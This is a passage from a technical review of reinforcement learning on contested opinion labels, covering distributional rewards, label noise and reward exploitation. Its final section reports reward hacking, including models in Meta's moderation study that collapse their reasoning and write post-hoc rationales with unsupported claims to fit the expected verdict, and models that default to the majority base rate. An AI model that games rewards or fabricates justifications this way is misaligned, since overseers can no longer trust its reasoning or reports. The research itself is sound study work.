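advantage = (H × aᵢ − H × mean) / (H × standard deviation) = (aᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

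The formula Wu and colleagues give divides by the standard deviation, so the weight cancels, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A comment with H = 0.97 therefore has no more influence than one with H = 0.3. Their appendix mentions no other scaling, only groups of four answers, no KL penalty and the default settings of the TRL library.

Unanimous items are the exception because their H is 0, so every answer earns 0 and the policy learns nothing from them. In the full collections, all annotators chose the same emotion for 23 per cent of the MSP-Podcast clips and 22 per cent of the GoEmotions comments. The weight therefore mainly removes the clearest examples from training. Developers who want to emphasize disputed items could multiply the advantage by H after the division, or skip the division.

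If the weight cancels, it should make almost no difference on ChaosNLI, where 100 people rarely all agree. Yet accuracy there was 3.2 points higher with the weight. That may well be chance, since Wu and colleagues trained each version only once and tested it on about 620 pairs. On GoEmotions, the weighted version had slightly lower accuracy and a larger distance. These results don't show that the weighting works, but that doesn't weaken the case for the distributional reward itself.

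### Rewarding the spread of sampled answers

A model may need to give an answer instead of percentages, for instance when a researcher samples 1,000 simulated respondents. In that case the aim is for 600 of the answers to be "hateful". Fan (2026), in *Beyond Sharpening*, shows exactly which part of the match reward prevents this. If q(a) is the probability that the policy gives answer a, then

chance of a match = ½ × Brier score + ½ × Σ q(a)²

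Here the Brier score is a reward, so higher is better. The sum is the chance that two sampled answers are the same. It doesn't depend on the key at all, and it grows whenever the policy concentrates on one answer. For the six-to-four comment, with a new vote as the key each time:

| Policy answers "hateful" | Chance of a match | Half the chance that two answers agree | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
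| 50% of the time | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.52 | 0.26 | **0.26** |
| 80% | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| 100% | **0.60** | 0.50 | 0.10 |

If the developer subtracts from each answer's match reward the share of the other answers in its group that are identical to it, the best policy gives each answer as often as annotators do. For this to work, the developer must not divide the rewards by their standard deviation and must also correct for the group average.

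Fan shows that subtracting the ordinary average brings back the agreement term with a weight of 1/(G − 1), where G is the group size. With eight answers, the policy would end up answering "hateful" about 62 per cent of the time instead of 60. With two answers, the weight is 1 and the whole match reward returns, as it did in Gao and colleagues' experiment. Fan's correction works for groups of three or more. Fan tested the method in simulations of problem solving, not on human opinions. Fan also restored the agreement term near the end of training to improve single answers.

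*ACE-Align* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares two other rewards for sampled answers. Models answer international survey questions as a person from one of 14 countries, with details such as gender and education. One baseline rewards each answer with the share of respondents who chose it. This share is the expected value of a match reward, so the policy still does best by always choosing the most common answer, even though the reward uses the complete survey distribution.

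The other baseline compares the human share with the share of the policy's own sampled answers:

reward = ln(human share) − ln(share in the group)

An answer earns a positive reward if the policy gives it less often than people do. Suppose seven of eight answers to the six-to-four comment are "hateful". After the small smoothing correction that Luo and colleagues use, each "hateful" answer earns −0.33 and the single "not hateful" answer earns +0.88. If five of eight are "hateful", both rewards are close to zero, so they provide little incentive to change the policy. If all eight are "hateful", they all earn the same reward, so GRPO can't make "not hateful" more likely.

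Luo and colleagues score a model by how close its distribution is to the survey's, counting errors between neighbouring options as smaller, with 100 as a perfect match. These are the averages for prompts that specified one personal detail:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 81.3 | 78.3 |
| Reward: survey share | 80.4 | 76.2 |
| Reward: under-sampled answers | 83.9 | 77.9 |
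| Supervised: most common answer only | 80.3 | 79.5 |
| ACE-Align | 85.9 | 83.5 |

Rewarding the survey share made both models worse, as the theory predicts. Rewarding under-sampled answers did better for both models, but it still left Qwen slightly below its starting score. The first reward was used with proximal policy optimization and the second with GRPO, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. ACE-Align itself is a supervised method that trains the model first on the most common answers, then on how the distribution shifts when one detail changes, for instance from urban to rural.

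### Is reinforcement learning necessary?

If developers already have the votes, they can train directly on a proper scoring rule. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) points out that this reaches the same optimum as reinforcement learning without the noise from sampling answers. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning already works this way, since it maximizes the logarithmic score, which is one such rule. *SanSi* (2026) used both supervised training and reinforcement learning to train a model that chooses among fixed options. The reward for reinforcement learning was correctness minus the stated probability. Across three runs, accuracy was 71.6 to 71.7 per cent with reinforcement learning and 71.3 to 72.6 per cent with supervised training. Calibration was somewhat better with reinforcement learning.

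Supervised training also performs well on opinions. In Luo and colleagues' study, SimLLM, which fits the model's option probabilities to survey data, scored 84.5 with Llama, higher than either reinforcement-learning baseline. ACE-Align's lead over SimLLM was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On ChaosNLI pairs derived from image captions, an older and smaller classifier trained on annotator shares outperformed SHALA-LLM, with a distance of 0.181 versus 0.191 and accuracy of 79.4 versus 77.5 per cent. SHALA-LLM did better on pairs from more varied texts.

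In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) tested how much survey data this takes. They fine-tuned four models on individual answers from the General Social Survey, the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies. For each question and demographic group, they divided how often two of the model's answers agreed by how often two respondents' answers agreed. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers are as varied as people's, and a higher ratio means they are less varied.

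Before training, three of the four models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth was close to 1. After about 3,000 examples, all four were within 10 per cent of the human level on all three surveys. Training on small datasets could make the ratio worse. The fourth model's ratio rose to 2.2 on the General Social Survey before it recovered.

So one recorded answer per example is enough to prevent mode collapse in a trained language model. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the model's variety must approach the human level as its distribution approaches the human one. But a model can match the human level of variety without matching human opinions. A policy that calls the six-to-four comment hateful 40 per cent of the time has the same 52 per cent chance of repeating itself as one that calls it hateful 60 per cent of the time.

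Huang, Li and Shao (2025), in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, ask whether a fine-tuned model estimates opinion more accurately than the survey answers it was trained on. They took small samples from five large surveys and treated the full surveys as the truth. The samples' own percentages had an average error of 0.135 on a measure of distance between distributions. Directly fine-tuned models had errors of 0.119 to 0.139, so they were at best slightly more accurate than the samples themselves.

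Huang and colleagues reduced the error to between 0.103 and 0.113 by also training on differences between groups. If younger people rate sports cars higher than older people do in many parts of the sample, the model can use that pattern to correct its estimate for a small group. They calculate that this method needs 53 to 69 per cent fewer real answers for the same accuracy.

Reinforcement learning is more clearly useful when the model must reason before it states a distribution. Surveys rarely record reasoning that a model could imitate, but a proper scoring rule can reward the final probabilities regardless of the reasoning that led to them. It is still uncertain whether such reasoning makes the probabilities more accurate. Wu and colleagues' results can't resolve this because their training prompts told the model to write only the probabilities.

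### Too few votes

One vote per item may be enough to train a model, but checking the model's estimates takes more. Suppose a model correctly states that 60 per cent of people would call a comment hateful. If five annotators label the comment, the share who call it hateful will differ from 60 per cent by 17 points on average. With 100 annotators, the average gap would be about 4 points. A developer with five votes per comment therefore can't tell a good estimate from a mediocre one on any single comment, and has to average over many comments.

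Having few votes per item also makes rewards based on vote shares unreliable during training. If five people label a comment that would divide the public 80 to 20, they will all agree about a third of the time, and SHALA-LLM would then discard the comment as unanimous. Collecting 100 judgements per item, as for ChaosNLI, avoids most of this problem but costs far more. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh compare training a classifier on vote shares with training it on single labels drawn from them. They find that the two methods converge to different solutions even when the target distribution is the same.

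### Whose distribution?

A proper scoring rule rewards a model for accurately predicting the votes of whichever people supplied the labels. Suppose that a comment mocks a religion, and 20 per cent of the annotators belong to it. If 90 per cent of them and 52.5 per cent of the others call the comment hateful, then 60 per cent of all the annotators do. A model that predicts 60 per cent gets the best possible expected score, although that figure describes neither group. On a website where members of the religion make up 40 per cent of users, the right figure would be 67.5 per cent.

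Singh and colleagues, who favour training on the distribution of annotators' labels, cite evidence that demographics affect how annotators judge politeness. Developers can name a group in the prompt, as Luo and colleagues did, but narrower groups have fewer respondents. Luo and colleagues discarded comparisons where either group had fewer than ten respondents. No scoring rule can determine whether the relevant public is the website's users, the people a comment targets or the whole country.

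### From a percentage to a decision

When a model outputs 60 per cent for a comment, the website still has to decide whether to remove it. If the website removes every comment above 50 per cent, it will make the same decisions as it would using a policy that outputs only the majority label, and the four dissenters will be overruled just as often.

The percentage lets the website choose a different threshold. If the website considers removing a harmless comment three times as bad as leaving up a hateful one, it should remove only comments that score above 75 per cent, so this one stays up. If it weighs them the other way round, the threshold is 25 per cent and the website removes it. It could also send everything between 25 and 75 per cent to a human moderator. These choices depend on the scores being accurate between the extremes, since moving the threshold has little effect if nearly every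 score is close to 0 or 100.

The calculation treats the share of "hateful" votes as the chance that the comment is hateful, which is a choice. Someone who thinks the people a comment targets should decide whether it is hateful would use the share of "hateful" votes among those people instead. A proper scoring rule can reward a model for reporting either share accurately, but the website has to decide which one to act on.

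## How much label error can the training absorb?

Whichever reward developers choose, some of the labels behind it will be wrong, because annotators misread comments and researchers recode survey answers badly. Most research on training with wrong labels concerns mathematics and code, where a researcher can corrupt a correct answer key on purpose and measure the damage. Some papers conclude that reversing 40 per cent of the rewards does little harm, while another calls wrong labels "destructive". Much of the disagreement comes from treating errors that change at random from one answer to the next the same as errors that stay fixed in the answer key.

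### Youden's index

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, sort a policy's answers to a prompt into good and bad, and describe a checker by two error rates:

- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of bad answers that earn the reward.
- The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of good answers that don't.

Youden's index combines them:

J = 1 − FPR − FNR

J is the chance that a good answer earns the reward minus the chance that a bad one does. A perfect checker has a J of 1, and one that gives rewards at random has a J of 0. If both error rates are 30 per cent, good answers earn the reward 70 per cent of the time and bad ones 30 per cent, so J = 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

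Let p be the probability that the policy gives a bad answer, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards in a large group. GRPO then changes p in three steps:

1. The average advantage of a good answer exceeds that of a bad answer by J/σ.
2. This gap pushes the logit of p down by p(1 − p) × J/σ, times the learning rate η.
3. A small change in the logit changes p by p(1 − p) times as much.

Together these give the equation

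rate of change of p = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of training:

- If J is positive, bad answers become rarer and eventually disappear.
- If J is zero, p has no systematic direction and only drifts by chance.
- If J is negative, bad answers multiply until they replace the good ones.

J is the same quantity as the factor 2s − 1 in the earlier derivation for contested comments. If the key for the six-to-four comment is a newly drawn vote each time, and "hateful" counts as the good answer, J is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

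Rad and colleagues describe the effect of errors when J is positive as "rate, not fate", meaning that errors slow training without changing where it ends. The number of steps needed is roughly proportional to 1/J, so a J of 0.4 would take 2.5 times as many steps as a perfect checker. But errors also change σ, which makes the delay worse as the policy improves. When both error rates are 30 per cent, the equation implies that reducing bad answers from 50 to 10 per cent takes about three times as many steps as with a perfect checker, and reducing them from 50 to 1 per cent takes more than six times as many.

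The equation leaves out the KL penalty. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that with a penalty, errors also lower the policy's final accuracy, by an amount that depends on the penalty's weight. If both error rates are 30 per cent, the weight is 1 and half the policy's answers are good at the start, their formula gives a final accuracy of 69 per cent, compared with nearly 100 per cent for a perfect checker. At a more usual weight of 0.04, the difference is negligible.

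### The experiment on code

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training a 3-billion-parameter model on 10,239 Python problems. Unit tests checked whether each program was correct, and the researchers reversed some of the results at random. They trained for 1,410 steps without a KL penalty and repeated each set-up five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8 per cent of the held-out problems on the first attempt.

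| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The sign of J predicted the direction in every case, and a value only slightly below zero destroyed nearly all of the model's ability. The experiment can't confirm that errors leave the end result unchanged, because training stopped after two passes through the data, when the models trained with errors were still behind.

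At a J of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. The equation offers an explanation. While most answers are bad, as they were here, σ is smaller with false negatives than with false positives, so the policy learns faster with false negatives. Once most answers are good, σ is smaller with false positives, so a model that already matches most labels may lose more from random false negatives. Rad and colleagues instead relate the finding to their result for late training, but that result predicts the opposite, with faster progress when there are no false negatives.

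### Winner takes all

A prompt can have several good answers, and Rad and colleagues also work out how these compete. If yᵢ is the share of the good answers that are of kind i, then yᵢ changes in proportion to

J × yᵢ × (yᵢ − Σ yⱼ²)

where the sum covers all kinds of good answer. Suppose that the policy explains a correct "hateful" by a slur 50 per cent of the time, by mockery of a religion 30 per cent and by a hint of violence 20 per cent. The sum of squares is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. The first explanation is above that figure, so it becomes more common, and the other two become rarer until only the first is left.

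Sinha and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about common answers by a different route, but Rad and colleagues also account for errors. While J is positive, errors slow the competition among good answers but don't change which one wins. When J is negative, the bad answers compete in this way instead, and the most common one takes over.

### The dispute over wrong and random labels

According to this theory, random rewards have a J of zero and should teach a model nothing. Yet *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) reports that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct labels. Labels that were supposedly all wrong produced a gain within about 5 points of the gain from correct ones.

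Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, describe three competing explanations for the gains from random rewards:

- GRPO's clipping rule may strengthen habits the model already has, such as reasoning in the style of computer code.
- The model may have seen the test. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6 per cent of them correctly, while Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8 per cent.
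- Stronger models may benefit from almost any further training. Researchers who favour this explanation calculate that the effect of clipping is too small to matter, and found gains in some models outside the Qwen family.

Gupta and Joshi consider the question open. In the original experiments, Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and even Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition. Random rewards therefore seem to bring out abilities that certain models already have.

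Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, examined the supposedly wrong labels that Shao and colleagues had collected, which were answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B that did not match the official key. They found that eight in a sample of 20 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but only one in the key, and in other cases the checking program did not recognize the same answer in another format. After a fuller check by GPT-5 Pro, by a second model as judge and by manual inspection, they removed 16.4 per cent of the labels as correct and kept 12,769 that were wrong.

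Training on these wrong labels produced lower accuracy than training on correct ones, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 points on AIME and 8.5 points on AMC, another competition. It did no better than rewarding the model only for putting its answer in a box, so much of the apparent benefit of wrong labels may come from teaching the model the expected format. When Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers as labels, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. The theory doesn't explain a fall of that size, because a random number rarely matches any answer and J stays close to zero.

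"Destructive" is a strong word for some of these results. With 10 per cent of labels wrong, the average loss was 1.5 points. With 50 per cent wrong, the best of several algorithms scored just over 3 points below clean training on MATH-500. Lv and colleagues, whom Zhu and Kang criticize for overstating robustness, found a loss of 3.8 points on the same test when they reversed the rewards for 40 per cent of questions. The papers used different models and methods, but they report fairly similar losses on this test despite drawing different conclusions.

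The evidence most relevant to opinion labels comes from errors made by human annotators. Zhu and Kang took 600 training items from BIRD, a collection of questions that annotators had translated into the database query language SQL. One researcher proposed corrections and another checked them, which changed 372 of the 600 items (62 per cent). Zhu and Kang then trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on both the original and the corrected items. On a separately corrected test set, the models were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate when trained on the original items.

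### Random flips and fixed wrong keys

In Rad and colleagues' experiment, a script reversed verdicts independently for each answer. A correct program might fail on one attempt and pass on the next, but over many attempts it still received more reward than an incorrect one. A wrong answer key, by contrast, never rewards the good answer, so the false-negative rate on that prompt is 100 per cent and J = −FPR. On an item with two options, the bad answer always matches the key, so J is −1.

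Suppose that a policy learns to label 100 comments, each on its own:

| | Random flips | Fixed wrong keys |
|---|---|---|
| Source of error | The program reverses 20% of rewards, chosen afresh for each answer | 20 of the 100 stored labels are wrong |
| J for the whole dataset | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| J for each comment | 0.6 on all 100 | 1 on 80, −1 on 20 |
| What the policy learns | 100 correct answers | 80 correct, 20 wrong |

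Random flips and fixed wrong keys produce the same overall error rate and the same overall J, but J is positive on every comment only with random flips. More training helps the policy overcome random flips, but with fixed wrong keys it reinforces 20 wrong answers.

Most errors in opinion labels repeat throughout training. If an annotator misreads a comment, the developer stores the wrong label in the answer key, and the program applies it every time the comment comes up. Errors that vary at random are more typical of a model acting as judge, which may give different verdicts on the same answer.

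In practice, a policy generalizes across similar comments. If careless slips are scattered among them, it can't distinguish the mislabeled ones, and the errors act much like random flips. Errors that follow a pattern don't average out. If annotators don't know that a certain phrase is a coded insult, they will label every comment that relies on it "not hateful", and J will be −1 for the whole class.

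Gupta and Joshi reconcile the conflicting papers in a similar way. The studies that found robustness used random flips, while Zhu and Kang used wrong labels that followed the model's own mistakes. The results from Lv and colleagues complicate this account. They reversed the rewards for whole questions, which makes J equal to −1 on each reversed question. With 40 per cent of questions reversed, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8 to 72.0 per cent, compared with 75.9 per cent without reversals. The model must have applied what it learned from the other questions to the reversed ones. But a Llama model collapsed with only 30 per cent reversed, even though the average J was 0.4, for which the theory predicts only a delay.

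*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) shows another reason that error rates alone are a poor guide to the harm errors do in training. In sums with decimals, training stalled if the checker accepted wrong answers slightly above or below the right one. Accepting only those on one side means fewer errors, but it could make the policy's accuracy collapse. The experiments concern errors that a policy can learn to exploit, unlike random flips.

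### Wrong labels that the policy can produce

A wrong label can mislead a policy only if the policy sometimes gives that answer. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call a wrong label active if the policy sometimes gives that answer and inactive if it never does. When the label is inactive, every answer in the group earns 0, so the policy learns nothing from the prompt. Youden's index, J, is zero for an inactive label and negative for an active one. If the wrong key to a mathematics problem appears in 10 per cent of the policy's incorrect answers, J is −0.1.

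Yang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 800 mathematics problems with different shares of wrong labels. Its average accuracy on six tests was 24.8 per cent before training. After training with 90 per cent of labels wrong, accuracy rose to 36.2 per cent if the wrong labels were inactive but fell to 21.7 per cent if they were active.

Inactive labels may explain why the SQL models lost so little accuracy when more than half of their labels were wrong. A complicated query can be wrong in many ways, so a model will rarely reproduce the annotator's mistake. Opinion labels usually have only a few options, so a model is much more likely to match a wrong one. For example, a wrong "not hateful" label is active as long as the policy sometimes answers "not hateful".

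Yang and colleagues also measured how far learning carries over between problems. With half of the labels wrong, the policy's most common answer became more accurate at a similar pace on correctly and wrongly labelled problems, and exceeded 60 per cent on both. Later in training, accuracy on the wrongly labelled problems fell behind. Their proof of the early improvement requires three conditions:

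- The policy starts out more likely to give the correct answer than the wrong label.
- Updates that improve answers to correctly labelled problems also improve answers to the others.
- The share of wrong labels stays below a threshold, which is higher when more of the learning carries over.

The second condition is plausible in mathematics, where the same algebra solves many problems, but less certain for opinions. Learning to recognize slurs may help a model label another comment that contains one, but not a comment that depends on irony or knowledge of a local dispute.

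How much error a model tolerates also depends on what it learned before reinforcement learning. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced correct labels with each model's own most frequent wrong answer. In most settings, results changed little when up to 30 per cent of the labels were wrong. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science when 70 per cent were wrong, but Llama models did worse in those subjects once half were wrong, as did a Qwen model on puzzles about graphs.

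In mathematics, Llama learned to match the wrong labels almost as easily as the correct ones, which suggests it was memorizing the labels. After further pretraining on mathematics and supervised training on written-out reasoning, another Llama model could improve with 70 per cent of labels wrong. A developer therefore can't assume that an error rate one model tolerated in mathematics will be safe for another model or subject.

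### Correcting for errors during training

El Mansouri and colleagues adjust the rewards for known error rates:

corrected reward = (reward − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR)

With both error rates at 30 per cent, the correction changes a reward of 1 to 1.75 and a reward of 0 to −0.75. A good answer then earns 0.7 × 1.75 − 0.3 × 0.75 = 1 on average, and a bad one earns 0.3 × 1.75 − 0.7 × 0.75 = 0, as they would with a perfect checker. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would cancel this correction, so El Mansouri and colleagues either omit the division or divide by an estimate of what the standard deviation would be without errors.

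Tests of the method used reward models that classified answers as right or wrong. One of these rejected 39 per cent of right answers to school mathematics problems and accepted 2 per cent of wrong ones. For a small Llama model trained with this reward model, the correction raised accuracy from 52.5 to 59.2 per cent, the largest gain in these tests. The largest gain in code was from 9.0 to 10.5 per cent.

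The method assumes that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is good, and that J is positive. In these experiments, the researchers also applied the same two error rates to every prompt. They estimated those rates from the 20 per cent of the training data they had set aside with trusted answers. Developers working with opinions would need trusted labels too, but contested comments have no single trusted label.

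If the correction uses the same error rates for every prompt and GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, then after GRPO subtracts the group average, the correction multiplies every advantage by 1/J, which is 2.5 in the example. That strengthens the reward relative to the KL penalty, but it can't change which answers the reward favours. On a comment with the wrong key, it pushes the policy harder towards the wrong answer. Zhu and Kang's results fit this analysis. They tested a related correction using the true error rates for the mathematics labels, but it brought no consistent improvement. On the SQL task, models that used it remained 5.1 to 16.3 points behind models trained on corrected labels.

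Yang and colleagues instead replace suspicious labels during training. Their method, online label refinement, waits for the first few passes through the data and then replaces a label with the policy's own most common answer if two conditions hold:

- The share of the policy's attempts that give its most common answer has risen over time.
- The current most common answer is also the one that has been most common over the whole of training so far.

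The table shows average accuracy on the six mathematics tests, with and without refinement:

| Share of labels wrong | Inactive errors: without | Inactive errors: with | Active errors: without | Active errors: with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 44.9% | 38.2% | 44.0% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 44.4% | 37.0% | 38.7% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 44.9% | 35.5% | 41.9% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 38.9% | 35.0% | 37.2% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 25.1% |

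Refinement helped in every case, by an average of 3.6 points for inactive errors and 3.9 for active ones. When active errors made half of the labels wrong, more than 90 per cent of the replacement labels were correct.

Unlike a single correction for the whole dataset, refinement can repair a fixed wrong key. But it assumes that an answer the policy gives more and more often is probably right. That is reasonable in mathematics, where correct reasoning leads to the same result and mistakes lead to many different ones. With opinion labels, a match reward makes the policy converge on the majority view whether or not the minority is mistaken. Refinement would then overwrite considered dissent as if it were an error. The training key would come to agree with the policy, and developers who looked only at the reward would see an improvement.

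### Youden's index for a group of people

In principle, "good" can also mean the answer that a particular group of people would give. J then measures whether training moves the policy towards that group's view or away from it. This interpretation is an inference from the theory, and Rad and colleagues neither propose nor test it.

Take a class of jokes about a religion, and suppose that its members would call all of them hateful. The stored majority label agrees with them on 35 per cent. The group's answer earns the reward 35 per cent of the time and the opposite answer earns it 65 per cent of the time, so

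J = 0.35 − 0.65 = −0.30

If the policy can't tell which jokes have which label, it learns to answer "not hateful" every time and never agrees with the group. If it can, it learns the stored labels and agrees with the group on 35 per cent of the jokes. A policy that started by answering at random would have agreed on half, so in both cases training moves it away from the group's view.

Every label in this example may accurately record the majority's opinion, which would leave no error for a correction method to repair. The group's overall figures can also be high. If the jokes make up 2 per cent of the dataset and the group agrees with the key on 95 per cent of everything else, its overall agreement is 93.8 per cent and its J is about 0.88. Developers would find the negative value only by calculating J separately for the jokes, which requires a record of how members of the group voted.

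### What a test on opinion labels would need

Almost all of this evidence comes from mathematics, code and SQL. Gupta and Joshi count 46 studies that trained a policy. Of these, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Zhu and Kang do not settle whether models are as sensitive to wrong labels in more open-ended domains.

Their SQL experiment could serve as a template, because it compares the same items before and after correction. Correcting opinion labels is harder, since researchers can't run a comment on a database to see whether the label is right. They could ask annotators to review their own labels, as in *VariErr NLI*, and change only the labels that the annotators themselves withdraw. The experiment would also need:

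- a third version of the labels, with as many errors as the original but scattered at random, to find out whether real annotators' errors do more harm
- test items with many votes each, so that researchers can compare the policy's answers with each group's judgements as well as with the majority label
- a training run that rewards only the correct format, to measure how much improvement has nothing to do with the labels
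- several families of models and repeated runs, since Llama and Qwen responded so differently to similar errors

*VariErr NLI* already marks the labels annotators withdrew and has almost as many items as the SQL experiment, though it probably contains more errors than ordinary data.

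## How do models exploit a reward built on opinion labels?

Random mistakes in an answer key mostly slow training. But a model can also earn the reward by following patterns in the key that have little to do with the question. The fullest account of this with human judgements is *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), in which Meta researchers trained models to decide whether posts and accounts break the company's rules.

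### The moderation task

The model receives the content, the written rules and details of the account, such as its name, stated country and number of followers. It works through the rules step by step, then outputs "true" or "false" for each rule and for the final verdict. Liu and colleagues used three such tasks from Meta's production data.

The answer key records experts' rulings. The people who write the rules first label a few hundred examples, then spend a couple of months training reviewers, who produce a few hundred labels a week. Corrections add several more weeks. Going from a few hundred labels to a few thousand takes months and costs at least ten times as much.

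Liu and colleagues trained with GRPO and left out the KL penalty because their models did better without it. They began by rewarding final verdicts that matched the human label.

### Length collapse and invented reasons

Accuracy soon stopped improving under the match reward, and the explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. Many became an empty phrase followed by "true" or "false". The reward depends only on whether the verdict matches the label, so training favors reasoning only if it makes a match more likely. A model usually has to work through a long sum to get it right, but it can often choose correctly between two verdicts without any reasoning.

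*Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* reports the same collapse in a model trained on hateful and propagandistic memes. The collapse also happens when the answer key is factual. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (Bin Tarek and Beheshti, 2025) describes models that answer medical exam questions by simply stating the answer in the space meant for reasoning.

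As Meta's explanations shrank, automated checks found fewer factual errors in them. Liu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the length, since a shorter explanation makes fewer statements that could be wrong. The way training began also affected the explanations:

- Models trained only with reinforcement learning increasingly ignored their instructions and wrote unstructured or off-topic text.
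- Models that had supervised training first kept the required structure, but they made more unsupported claims. Their explanations were plausible and well organized, and they supported the expected verdict without being true to the content or the rules.

Liu and colleagues call these explanations post-hoc rationales, written to fit the label. The model never sees the label for the post it is judging, so it can only write reasons for the verdict it expects to match the label. If the verdict does match, GRPO reinforces the false claims along with it. The automated checks show that the reasons were unsupported, but not whether the model chose its verdict before writing them.

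### Scores near 0 or 1

A company needs a score as well as a verdict so that it can choose how cautious to be. Liu and colleagues use the probability that the model gives to its final "true" as the score. The model writes its reasoning first, so if the reasoning concludes that the post breaks a rule, "true" is almost certain to follow. Most scores are therefore close to 0 or 1.

To get intermediate scores, they sample several lines of reasoning and average the results:

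score = average of P("true" | content, reasoning) over the sampled reasoning

If three explanations lead to a probability of 0.99 and a fourth leads to 0.01, the score is the average, 0.745. Liu and colleagues judged the scores by recall at 90 per cent precision, which is the share of violations the model catches when 90 per cent of the posts it flags are real violations. On one task, sampling raised recall by 0.03 to 0.05, and using more than four samples brought no further improvement. A single random sample gave recall 0.03 higher than the model's most probable output did, so averaging added at most 0.02.

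Changing the prompt helped much more on another task. The model gave a first verdict, answered narrower questions such as whether the post contained a link, and then gave a final verdict. Recall was 0.59 with this method, compared with 0.05 without it.

An averaged score still measures how often the model's reasoning leads to each verdict, rather than how people would vote. It also stays extreme if the model has collapsed onto the majority label.

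### Paying for length and for better reasoning

Liu and colleagues then added two rewards. One favored explanations within a target range of lengths. The other was a judge's score of the answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria. For one task, the judge had to decide whether the reasoning correctly compared two profile pictures. The table gives F1, which combines the share of violations found with the share of flagged posts that are violations, for one task. Each figure has an uncertainty of about ±0.1.

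| Reward | Qwen3 8B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Match and format | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Match, format and length | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Match, format, length and rubric | 0.61 | 0.60 |

The length reward helped only one of the two models. The rubric helped both, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. These figures measure verdicts, so they don't show that the explanations became more truthful. A rubric also brings the judge's biases into the reward, as *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

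The study of memes uses a length reward that only sets a minimum. Reasoning above the minimum gets full credit, and reasoning a third of the minimum length gets about 14 per cent. This removes the incentive to write nothing, but a model could earn full credit by padding.

Bin Tarek and Beheshti instead subtracted points when the reasoning resembled phrases such as "the correct answer is", or when the model wrote too much before the reasoning section. On questions like those used in training, the rate of these violations fell from 23 to 5 per cent for a small Qwen model and from 11 to 6 per cent for a small Llama model. On other health questions, the Llama model's violation rate rose from 32 to 36 per cent and its accuracy fell from 20 to 15 per cent. Each test had 200 questions, so the Llama changes may be due to chance.

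### Training with far fewer labels

In Meta's most favourable result, Qwen2.5-VL 7B trained only with reinforcement learning on a few hundred examples often matched or beat the same model after supervised training on tens of thousands. One task used 661 examples and another used 200. Liu and colleagues estimate that reinforcement learning needs about a tenth as much data.

Their higher estimate, a hundredth, depends on filtering the training examples. They sampled six answers from Qwen3 8B for each of 677 examples and kept the 61 on which its verdicts differed. Training on those 61 gave an F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for all 677. GRPO's formula helps explain this, because a group of answers that all earn the same reward provides no training signal.

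The filter compares the model's answers with one another, so a company could run it before collecting labels and pay reviewers only for the selected posts. With so few posts to label, the company could afford several reviewers for each. But the higher estimate comes from one task, and the baseline is supervised training on unfiltered data.

### Answering with the base rate

When one label is much more common than the other, a model can earn a high reward by always giving it. If 5 per cent of posts break a rule, answering "no violation" every time matches 95 per cent of the labels. A model that catches 80 per cent of the violations but wrongly flags 6 per cent of the harmless posts matches only 93.3 per cent, although it is far more useful.

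Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) observed something similar with hospital records in *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text*. Their model predicted whether patients would be readmitted, with a reward of 1 for a correct prediction and −1 otherwise. In the test data, 22 per cent of patients were readmitted, but the model predicted readmission for only 6 per cent. Its macro-F1 fell from 0.620 before reinforcement learning to 0.586 after. When the researchers drew equal numbers of training examples from each outcome, macro-F1 rose to 0.652.

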